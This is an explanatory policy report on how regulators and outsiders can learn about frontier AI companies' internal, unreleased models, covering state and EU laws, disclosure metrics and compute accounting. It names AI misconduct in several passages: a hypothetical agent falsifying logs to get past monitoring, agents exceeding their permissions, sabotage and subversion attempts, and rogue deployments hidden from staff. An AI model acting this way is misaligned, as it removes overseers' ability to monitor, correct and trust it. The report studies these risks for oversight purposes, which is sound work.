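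The Act is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which matter most here. Its strictest duties for such models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. There is no revenue test. But the Act covers a general-purpose model only once its provider has placed it "on the market", and has no separate rule for a model that a company only puts into service. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it uses only internally.

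Pistillo's most persuasive argument relies on Recital 97 (recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law). Under it, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". This would cover most important internal models, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can change code or run experiments. Kwon and Casper make the same argument.

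However, under Recital 97 the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An assistant that books meeting rooms would surely qualify. A dispute could easily depend on what counts as "essential". A model that writes most of the code for the company's next product probably wouldn't qualify, but the company could argue that its engineers would have managed without it, only more slowly.

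Relying on Recital 97 has a further weakness, because EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, not to depart from them. Pistillo invokes this principle against a generous reading of a different recital. A court that gave "placing on the market" its ordinary meaning might decide that no recital can extend it to a model used only inside the company that developed it. However, Pistillo has some support from the European Commission, whose guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

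The remaining obstacle is the research exemption in Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models that a company builds and uses specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company that uses a model to speed up its AI research might claim this exemption, but "sole" rules out models with several uses, which includes most general-purpose models. "Scientific" also seems to exclude research aimed at products, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the company puts the system into service. Article 2(8) has the same limit, so it exempts testing before internal use but not the use itself.

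The Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, under which research is scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Developing a product or scaling up its production falls into a different category. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be scientific research, while using an agent to improve the next commercial model would not. This analogy is sensible, but a court could choose another. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court took that view, many more internal research models might fall outside the Act.

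Even if the Act applies, the information the regulator receives depends partly on the Act's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show compliance. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must write a Model Report for each model they place on the market, which must describe, among other things, the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. They must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, whether or not they release it.

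Kwon and Casper expect that for an internal-only model, regulators would mostly see the company's general safety framework, because Model Reports are due only when a model reaches the market. This seems inconsistent with their own reading of Recital 97. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company would seem to owe a Model Report too.

The four laws compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
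|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Close to California's | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk |
| **Revenue threshold for the fullest duties** | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| **Regular information on internal use** | Summary every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Published framework; annual audit | Safety framework; Model Report if the model counts as placed on the market |
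| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Serious incidents throughout the model's life |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |

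### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that these laws share. They wrote before New York's final amendments and did not cover Illinois, but their main points still hold.

One weakness is unclear scope, which is worst in the EU's rules but also affects the American laws. In California and New York, a company's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word, which might refer to the number of users, the length of time, the volume of work or how far the company relies on the results. The ambiguity has a limited effect because "extensively" appears only in the rule about frameworks. The duty to send summaries applies to internal use of any extent.

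A second weakness is that assessments are fixed while internal systems keep changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. To address this, the EU's Code requires an updated Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has new tools, but the company still decides which changes are material.

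Three months is also a long time in this industry. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for only thirty days before the public learned of it. A quarterly summary could therefore arrive after a model's entire period of unannounced internal use has ended. It would still be useful for models that stay internal permanently, but the regulator may learn about the others no sooner than the public does.

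The last weakness is that regulators must know a system exists before they can ask about it. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill. It would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, which is far more than any state can obtain. But officials would first have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. Through registration, New York's office will know which companies to question, but not which models to ask about.

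Kwon and Casper suggest tying legal duties to what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, rather than what the company calls it. They concede that regulators would still depend on the company to describe the system truthfully. A numerical trigger, such as the total computing power used to run a model, would be easier to check but might not reflect how dangerous the model is.

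### One internal-only model under every law

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in revenue and offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. On 1 February 2027, it gives the model to engineers in all four offices as an agent that writes code and runs experiments for the company's next commercial product. On 1 June, the company discovers that the agent has been falsifying logs to get past monitoring, and concludes that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

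On 1 February, no American regulator would be told about the new internal model. New York and Illinois would already have the company's disclosure statements, but a new internal model would not by itself require the company to change them. If the company had assessed the risks of using the model, California and New York would receive summaries by the end of April. Those summaries might describe the model in detail or cover it only in a general statement about internal agents. If the company had told California that it would report every six months, California might not receive its summary until the end of July. New York could refuse such a schedule.

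The company would have to report the falsified logs to New York and Illinois by 4 June and to California by 16 June. This would be the first report required to be about this model specifically. If the company had decided that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, it would not have to report it to any of the three states. The Illinois auditor could discover the model during 2028, a year or more after engineers started using it.

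In Europe, the answer depends on which reading of the law prevails. On Pistillo's reading, the company put a system into service on 1 February, when its Dublin engineers started work, and its duties to the EU began then. On a narrower reading, the company has no duties for this model. The EU might still get a hint of the model later if the company has signed the Code. The Model Report for its next commercial release must outline how the company plans to develop that product further over the following six months, including through the use of other AI models, so the internal agent could first be mentioned in a report on a different model.

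The public could learn from the company's framework how it handles internal use in general, and could find the company on New York's list of large developers. Neither document would have to mention the agent.

A slightly smaller model would be subject to far fewer reporting requirements. If the company had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, the agent would exceed the EU's threshold but fall below those in California and New York, and almost certainly the one in Illinois. SB 53 would then encourage the company to report the falsified logs but not require it to. If the model had been its original size but the company had earned $400 million, California and New York would receive no summaries. The company would still have to report the deception to both states, but neither could fine it for failing to do so.

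## What should companies disclose about internal use?

None of these laws makes a company publish how much work its internal models do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released figures in 2026 anyway, but each counted something different.

### What companies volunteered in 2026

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that went into production and that the company could attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary software tools rather than people. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that a securities filing put the share above 90% for that month. But a share of lines doesn't show how closely engineers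 directed the work, which could range from specifying every function to typing a one-sentence request.

Anthropic also calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold rise would mean for research as a whole. Coding is only part of the job, so the answer depends on how well extra code can make up for the work that has not sped up. For example, in a standard economic model that gives equal weight to code and all other work, eight times the code and no more of anything else would yield 8^(1/2), or about 2.8, times the output. In every model Kwa tried, the gain per researcher was more than twofold, assuming a line of new code is as good as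 a line of old code.

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's estimate was lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If both estimates are right, a line of code written by Claude may be worth less than a line used to be, or a chip shortage may be slowing the company's research even though each researcher gets more done.

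In September, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well people oversee the company's agents and how it divides its computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

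Claude was therefore rating itself, using written records. Work that leaves little trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers abandon an idea, would hardly count. The result also depends heavily on how the rater distinguishes leading from collaborating. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, so a slightly more generous rater could put the share it led well above 26%.

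Anthropic's spring documents on Claude Mythos Preview gave rates of misbehaviour without a total, but the September figures included one. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. A real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed the 50 or so most urgent. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot.

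OpenAI measured use in money and time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI's November follow-up, which has the same main title (*Research acceleration*, 2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Spending rises when agents do more, but also when staff switch to a more expensive model or leave a wasteful agent running all night. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

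The November report also estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated at four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For similar rates in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which would inflate the rates if agents do worse on those tasks. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the rate can rise because agents have improved or because staff have learned which tasks not to give them.

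Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab measured its pace with an internal index of model capability, which outsiders cannot reproduce. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since AI may be doing a lot of work that only keeps progress on its old trend as further improvements become harder to find. The statements could also differ because the pace changed within a month, or because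 one came from a careful measurement and the other from an interview.

### One task under four measures

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up part of the training code, corrects it once, and merges the 400 lines it wrote. All 400 lines would count toward Anthropic's share of code written by Claude. The task would probably count as collaboration in Anthropic's automation index, so it would add nothing to the 26%. OpenAI would not count it as a success in its completion rate, because the engineer stepped in. Google DeepMind would count it among the 88% of changes that needed a human.

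A company could therefore report 90% on one measure and 12% on another for the same month's work. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three companies, or for concluding that Anthropic automates more than Google DeepMind. Comparing a company's figures over time is safer, provided its method stays the same. None of the headline figures separates released models from unreleased ones, so even accurate figures are little help in measuring the use of undeclared models.

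### Charnock and colleagues' list

Charnock and colleagues start from what outsiders would need to know to judge whether internal use is safe. They group their questions into four categories. Two questions from each category appear below, with the reason for asking and the likely downside of answering.

| Head | What to disclose | Reason | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models relate to public ones, for example as fine-tuned versions | Outsiders can infer what safety training a model had and trace its influence on later models | Rivals may learn of a new training run before release |
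| **Capabilities** | Scores on tests of AI research skill, such as RE-Bench | A sudden jump gives early warning | Long tests take effort and computing power to run reliably |
| **Usage** | How long agents work without human steering: seconds, minutes, hours or days | Longer runs allow larger accidents | High autonomy may attract public or regulatory scrutiny |
| **Usage** | Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how | Unnoticed errors or sabotage could pass into later models | The answer may expose gaps in oversight |
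| **Safety mitigations** | Which safeguards are in place, such as monitors and required approvals | Outside experts can judge them and suggest improvements | Attackers, or a misaligned model, may learn what to evade |
| **Safety mitigations** | How the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards | An untested safeguard gives little assurance | Published failures may damage its reputation or help attackers |
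| **Governance** | Which uses are prohibited, such as a model changing its own weights | Outsiders can see which dangers the company has considered | Weak rules look bad |
| **Governance** | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are | Access bears on misuse by insiders and on concentration of power | The answer reveals internal structure |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these drawbacks by publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to outsiders they trust. They consider it fairly safe to describe training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but warn that details of the safeguards that catch violations could help someone get past them. They are less confident that this approach would prevent the problems caused by embarrassment. A company that must publish what it finds may search less thoroughly for problems, which would leave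 its own managers worse informed too. It may also point to a rival with weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

If companies can't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training pipeline human experts review. These are sensible safety questions but a poor starting point for discovering undeclared use, because none covers how many internal models exist, what work they do or how much of it. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments and how long each had been running, but gave both lower priority. For an overseer who doesn't know which models exist, a dated list of them should probably come first. This would take little extra work,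 since the researchers expect companies to need an inventory before they can report anyway.

They prefer regular reports on internal use to a section in the documents that accompany a new model, because some internal work never leads to a release. A company would report after any significant change in use, and at least every 90 days. Use can change quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was still the default AI tool inside the company for the first few months after the public release of Codex. A year after that, OpenAI's agents were working three times as many hours as its researchers.

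### Fourteen metrics

Most items on the list are descriptions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that a company could track over time. They are meant to show how far AI has taken over AI research, whether that speeds up progress, and how it affects the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if a company's oversight stays the same, for example because agents make more mistakes or produce more work for people to check.

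Five of the metrics come from experiments. A company would test models on AI research tasks, and compare how AI, people and mixed teams perform on them. It would instruct a model to sabotage research and record how often its oversight systems detect it, and test models for misaligned behaviour. It would also track how much less computing power it needs each year to reach a given level of performance.

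Two metrics come from staff surveys, one about how AI affects productivity and one about its role in high-stakes decisions. Companies already run productivity surveys. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic suspected the true figure was somewhat lower.

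Three metrics come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI-produced work proves defective under different levels of review, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the distribution of computing power, the share of research spending that goes on computing, and the permissions AI systems hold.

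An overseer looking for undeclared use needs to know what models are doing. Experiments mostly measure what models could do, but five of the other metrics are especially relevant.

**AI in high-stakes decisions.** Staff would fill in a short survey whenever the company approves a major step, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. They would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and how closely people checked its work. The results would not show whether the decisions were good, or how much AI influences the company through thousands of smaller choices. Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their own reputations. A company could make its reliance on AI look lower by defining "high-stakes" narrowly, or by having someone reword each recommendation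 before adopting it.

**Researchers' time.** Software would classify what is on researchers' screens, then report the average share of time they spend on each activity. A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing agents would be strong evidence of automation. OpenAI included researchers' use of time in its November report. Staff may reasonably object to the surveillance. The software would also miss thinking done away from the computer and, more importantly, work that agents do overnight while nobody is at a screen. If the company counts every glance at an agent's output as review, its oversight will look more thorough than it is.

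**Subversion incidents.** The company would record each attempt by an AI system to sabotage an experiment, plant a hidden weakness in code or manipulate a test. It would also note what happened, how it found out, how severe the incident was and whether the behaviour seemed goal-directed. The company can only count the attempts it detects, so poor monitoring will make its record look better. It could also lower the count by classifying incidents as bugs or by lifting restrictions that agents would otherwise try to get round.

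Planted tests would help readers interpret the number of incidents a company reports. If a company's monitors catch 60% of the sabotage attempts it stages, and they find 12 real ones, the true number may be nearer 20 (12 / 0.6). Even 20 could be too low, because a model trying to hide is probably harder to catch than one following a tester's instructions.

**Headcount.** Fewer researchers doing the same amount of work would suggest automation, and would leave fewer people to check the results. Outsiders can estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn, so it is one of the few figures a company cannot fully control. However, AI may make researchers more valuable before it replaces them, so a company could automate most of its research while hiring more people. Funding and changes of strategy also affect headcount. A company could appear less automated by counting product engineers as researchers,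 which Chan and colleagues would not allow.

**Permission lists.** The company would list what AI systems are allowed to do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human approval each action needs. This takes relatively little work, since anyone who gives agents access has to make these decisions anyway. But staff may grant exceptions freely, and agents may exceed their permissions, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. A company could also make its list look strict by requiring approval for everything while letting staff approve requests without reviewing them. Publishing how many requests staff refused, and how long they typically took to decide, would make this harder to hide.

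Companies can also make a figure look better through their choice of sample, without falsifying anything. In one test, Anthropic examined whether its models could suggest a better next step than a researcher had taken. The company first picked 129 cases in which the researcher was about to take a detour, and Mythos Preview suggested a better step in 64% of them. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results. Publishing only the 64% would have misled readers, even if the company had described it accurately.

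Whether a company looks better reporting more automation or less depends on the audience. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation for fear of government intervention. Investors may want to see more automation, and Anthropic's figure of over 90% appeared in a securities filing. A company could use accurate figures to impress investors with its share of AI-written code and to reassure a regulator with its share of human-led decisions. Overseers should therefore ask for the same few metrics every time, with definitions fixed in advance.

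### Does disclosure feed competition?

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a high-level report and give more detail confidentially to regulators and trusted third parties such as METR. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics in confidence and possibly publish them as industry-wide totals. The obvious objection to disclosure is that rivals will copy a company's methods or hurry to catch up.

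Confidential tiers protect well against copying, because a public report can state that agents generate training data without explaining how. They do less to prevent racing, since even a summary can reveal that a company is relying much more on its agents. Charnock and colleagues accept that news of a large shift in computing power towards internal use could encourage racing, and would keep such figures confidential if necessary.

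Yet companies have been publishing this kind of news themselves. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months gives competitors a strong hint, as does a fourfold rise in AI use per researcher between August and November. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI had published its own a month earlier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, noted that companies rarely share such data. Both companies released it to support discussion of how to pace AI development, so competition does not always prevent disclosure, though companies will naturally volunteer the figures they mind sharing least.

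The competitive concern is better tested when an outsider chooses the evidence. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under an agreement that let Anthropic redact non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. In Anthropic's judgement, then, the competitive concern applies to some of the most useful information. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

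Under such an arrangement, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR can press for corrections. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it had reviewed. But the company still decides whom to invite and what to redact. A regulator could do more if legislators gave it legal powers to demand information and penalise false answers.

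An industry total hides each company's figure only if enough companies contribute to it. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. With five, a company can learn only the sum of the other four, though that may still reveal a good deal if one of them is much larger than the rest.

Delaying publication is a simpler form of protection. If the public report came 90 days after the confidential one, many of the models in it would already be on sale, given the two-month lead METR estimated for internal models. The public would not learn about a model in current use until later, but a regulator would already know about it. Giving all companies the same legal duty to disclose would also reduce the disadvantage of going first. OpenAI has called for companies to be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

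Charnock and colleagues would, for now, let companies decide what belongs in each tier. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a company could call almost anything sensitive. A reasonable default would be for companies to publish counts, dates and categories of use, and to keep methods and specific weaknesses confidential. A company that wanted to withhold a count would have to give the regulator its reasons.

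### An invented specimen report

Quillfen AI and all the figures below are invented. The middle column shows what the company would publish, and the right-hand column shows what it would give only to the regulator and an outside evaluator.

| **Quillfen AI (invented): internal use, July to September 2027** | **Public report** | **Confidential annex** |
|---|---|---|
| **Models in use** | Three: one on sale, one early version of it, and one unreleased model in use since 12 August | Names, versions, safeguards removed, and the date of every major change |
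| **Difference from public models** | The unreleased model is much better at finding software flaws and similar in biology | Full test results |
| **Tasks** | Writing code, running experiments, generating training data | The systems and training runs that each model worked on |
| **Amount** | 4.1 million agent runs, 62% of them by models not on sale | Monthly totals by model and task |
| **Autonomy** | Half of runs lasted under 40 minutes without human input; one in ten lasted over 9 hours | Full distribution, and the longest 20 runs |
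| **Review of changes to training code** | Human expert 71%, AI only 24%, none 5% | Defects found later, by type of review |
| **Permissions** | Agents may start small experiments; they need approval to change production code and may never change access controls | Complete list, with all 17 exceptions granted |
| **Approval requests** | 9,200, of which staff refused 310; median decision time 50 seconds | Log of requests |
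| **High-stakes decisions** | Six, two of which followed an AI recommendation largely unchanged | Description of each decision |
| **Subversion incidents** | 11 confirmed, one of them serious; monitors caught 34 of 50 planted attempts | Account of each incident and how staff found it |
| **People** | 410 researchers, of whom 380 can use the unreleased model | Numbers by team and seniority |
| **Corrections** | The previous report left out an early version that 12 staff were using | How the omission happened |
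| **Not measured** | Use by contractors, and agents running outside the central log | Estimated size of each gap |

The page gives totals alongside incidents and refusals so that readers can work out rates. It also states what the company did not measure, so readers are less likely to mistake a low number for a complete one. An evaluator with access to Quillfen's logs could check most of the rows. The number of models would be the hardest to verify. A team that left a fourth model out of the report could also have kept it out of the central log, though the model would still have needed chips to run on.

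## Can compute accounting reveal undeclared use?

Compute accounting means recording how much computing power an organisation has and what it uses that power for, so that an overseer can check the uses against the total. If the declared uses fall well short of the total, some uses may be undeclared.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced the term "compute accounting" for a narrower task, in which a cloud provider estimates how much computing power a customer uses. The provider can't determine from this estimate what kind of work the customer did, but even without other information, the total is an upper limit on the size of any single job. For example, a customer that has used a total of 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a provider's chips can't have trained a model there with 10^26 FLOP.

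An account of a whole company starts from an identity:

**chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = training + experiments + service to customers + internal inference**

The left side is all the computation the company performed in a given period. Peak speed is the most FLOP a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the average share of that peak the chips reach, after allowing for waiting, failed jobs and idle hours. On the right side, training means the final runs that produce finished models, and experiments are the other research leading up to them. Internal inference is the company's use of models for its own work. An overseer can subtract the four declared amounts from the left side, and undeclared use would appear in the remainder.

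### An invented quarter

Suppose a developer has one million chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. That is a realistic size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips and OpenAI 1.74 million. An H100 has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training.

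A quarter lasts about 7.9 million seconds. At 40% utilisation the chips perform 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6, or about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer declares 2.6 × 10^27: 0.2 × 10^27 for training, 1.0 × 10^27 for experiments, 1.2 × 10^27 for serving customers and 0.2 × 10^27 for internal inference. About 0.56 × 10^27 is left over, enough for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the American state laws start to apply.

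The 40% is a guess, however, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Utilisation | Total (10^27 FLOP) | Remainder (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.77 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 3.16 | 0.56 |
| 45% | 3.56 | 0.96 |

If the overseer knows only that utilisation lies between 35% and 45%, the remainder could be between 0.17 × 10^27 and 0.96 × 10^27. The difference between those figures equals nearly eight training runs of 10^26 each. The remainder is positive throughout the range, so the company does have something to explain, but at 33% utilisation it would disappear. Even a large remainder is not evidence of concealment, because staff may have forgotten to record a cancelled run or left chips idle for longer than was assumed in the average.

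Someone outside the company would have a much less precise estimate, because the number of chips is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives a 90% range for Anthropic of 842,000 to 1,717,000 H100 equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that range implies a quarterly total of 2.7 to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Satellite images, power records and checks on the chips might narrow the range, but for now the calculation requires the company's records.

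Counting chip-hours instead of FLOP avoids much of the problem with utilisation. A million chips supply about 2.2 billion chip-hours in a quarter, whatever their utilisation, and the software that assigns jobs to chips can record which job held which chips and for how long. An unrecorded job would then be much easier to spot. But if somebody labelled a secret training run as an experiment, the chip-hours would still add up. An overseer would also still need to know utilisation to compare a run with a legal threshold in FLOP.

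### Ten thousand agents

Suppose the same developer runs 10,000 undeclared agents day and night. Each writes 50 tokens a second, using a model that needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, roughly the amount needed to use 200 billion weights for each token. Together the agents use 10,000 × 50 × 4 × 10^11, or 2 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is about 0.05% of the 4 × 10^20 that the chips deliver. An overseer would have to know utilisation to within 0.02 percentage points to see the agents in the remainder.

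OpenAI's agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. At that ratio, 10,000 agents would correspond to a large research staff of about 10,000 people.

The calculation leaves out several things. Most importantly, chips generate text much less efficiently than they train models, because they spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the agents would need 500 chips. At 5%, they would need 4,000, or 0.4% of the fleet. Agents also read code, documents and their own earlier output, often many more tokens than they write, although a well-designed system can reuse much of that computation. On the other hand, they write nothing while waiting for programs to finish. The developer may also use a larger model, or run other models to monitor the agents. If all of this together meant the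 agents needed twenty times as many chips as the 500 above, they would still take up only 1% of the fleet's capacity.

Compute accounting is therefore least able to detect the kind of undeclared use that gives the strongest reason to worry about internal risk. A rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, could do a lot of damage with a few hundred chips.

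### How companies have divided their computing power

The identity is only as accurate as the entries on its right side, which companies rarely publish. The best-known attempt to reconstruct them covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports, based on documents shown to investors, that OpenAI was spending $3 billion on computing power for training and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also gave $1 billion for research, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion. It then added research and training to get about $5 billion for research and development, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company separated the two. If the research cost had been spread over three years, the total would have been $6 billion.

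Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5's run, probably the most expensive, Epoch AI multiplied estimates of the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of a chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). The three low figures give $130 million, and the three high ones give $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the total is more uncertain than any single factor because the uncertainties multiply.

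Part of this history is now out of date. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Neither breakdown separately counts what OpenAI's own staff and agents used. That use could fall under either heading, depending on the company's bookkeeping.

Final runs also account for a small share of compute spending at other developers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training data that models generate), models that were never released, and other research. These are shares of money, not of FLOP.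 Experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because they use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

The largest research entry is therefore also the vaguest. If a company reported "experiments: 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP", an overseer could not tell from the label alone whether the entry covered thousands of small tests or a model that staff had been using every day for months.

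Financial filings can help establish a company's total compute spending. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This cost rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter, as Parekh (2026) calculated in *AI*, to 58% in the third, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. More internal agents could produce such a rise, but so could a large training run, higher rents for chips or lower prices for customers.

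### Compute distribution and capital share

Two of the 14 metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues address this question directly. The first is the distribution of compute usage. A company would report the FLOP it spends on each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. If AI is taking over research, internal inference should grow, and comparing it with service to customers helps separate automation from ordinary growth. For example, if internal inference doubles while service to customers stays the same, the company is probably relying more on its own models, but if both double, the company may just have become bigger.

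Chan and colleagues rate the metric as fairly feasible, because companies probably already track their computing power closely to control costs and to reserve hardware months before a large run. Sorting computing power by purpose is harder. For this, they suggest one automatic classifier for jobs on the computing cluster and another for the logs of internal agents and chats. Anthropic's September measurements included how it divides its computing power, so at least one company can do some version of this.

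Efficiency gains can hide growth, however. If engineers cut the compute needed per token to a third, agents can do three times the work with the same internal inference compute. Definitions also differ between companies. The figures are highly sensitive too, because rivals could learn from them how much computing power a company has and how well it uses it. Chan and colleagues note that many developers stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

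The other metric, capital share, is easier to calculate:

**capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100**

As AI takes over people's work, the share of a company's total spending going to computing power should rise and the share going to salaries should fall. Companies already keep these figures for budgets and taxes, and publishing them reveals less than a full breakdown would.

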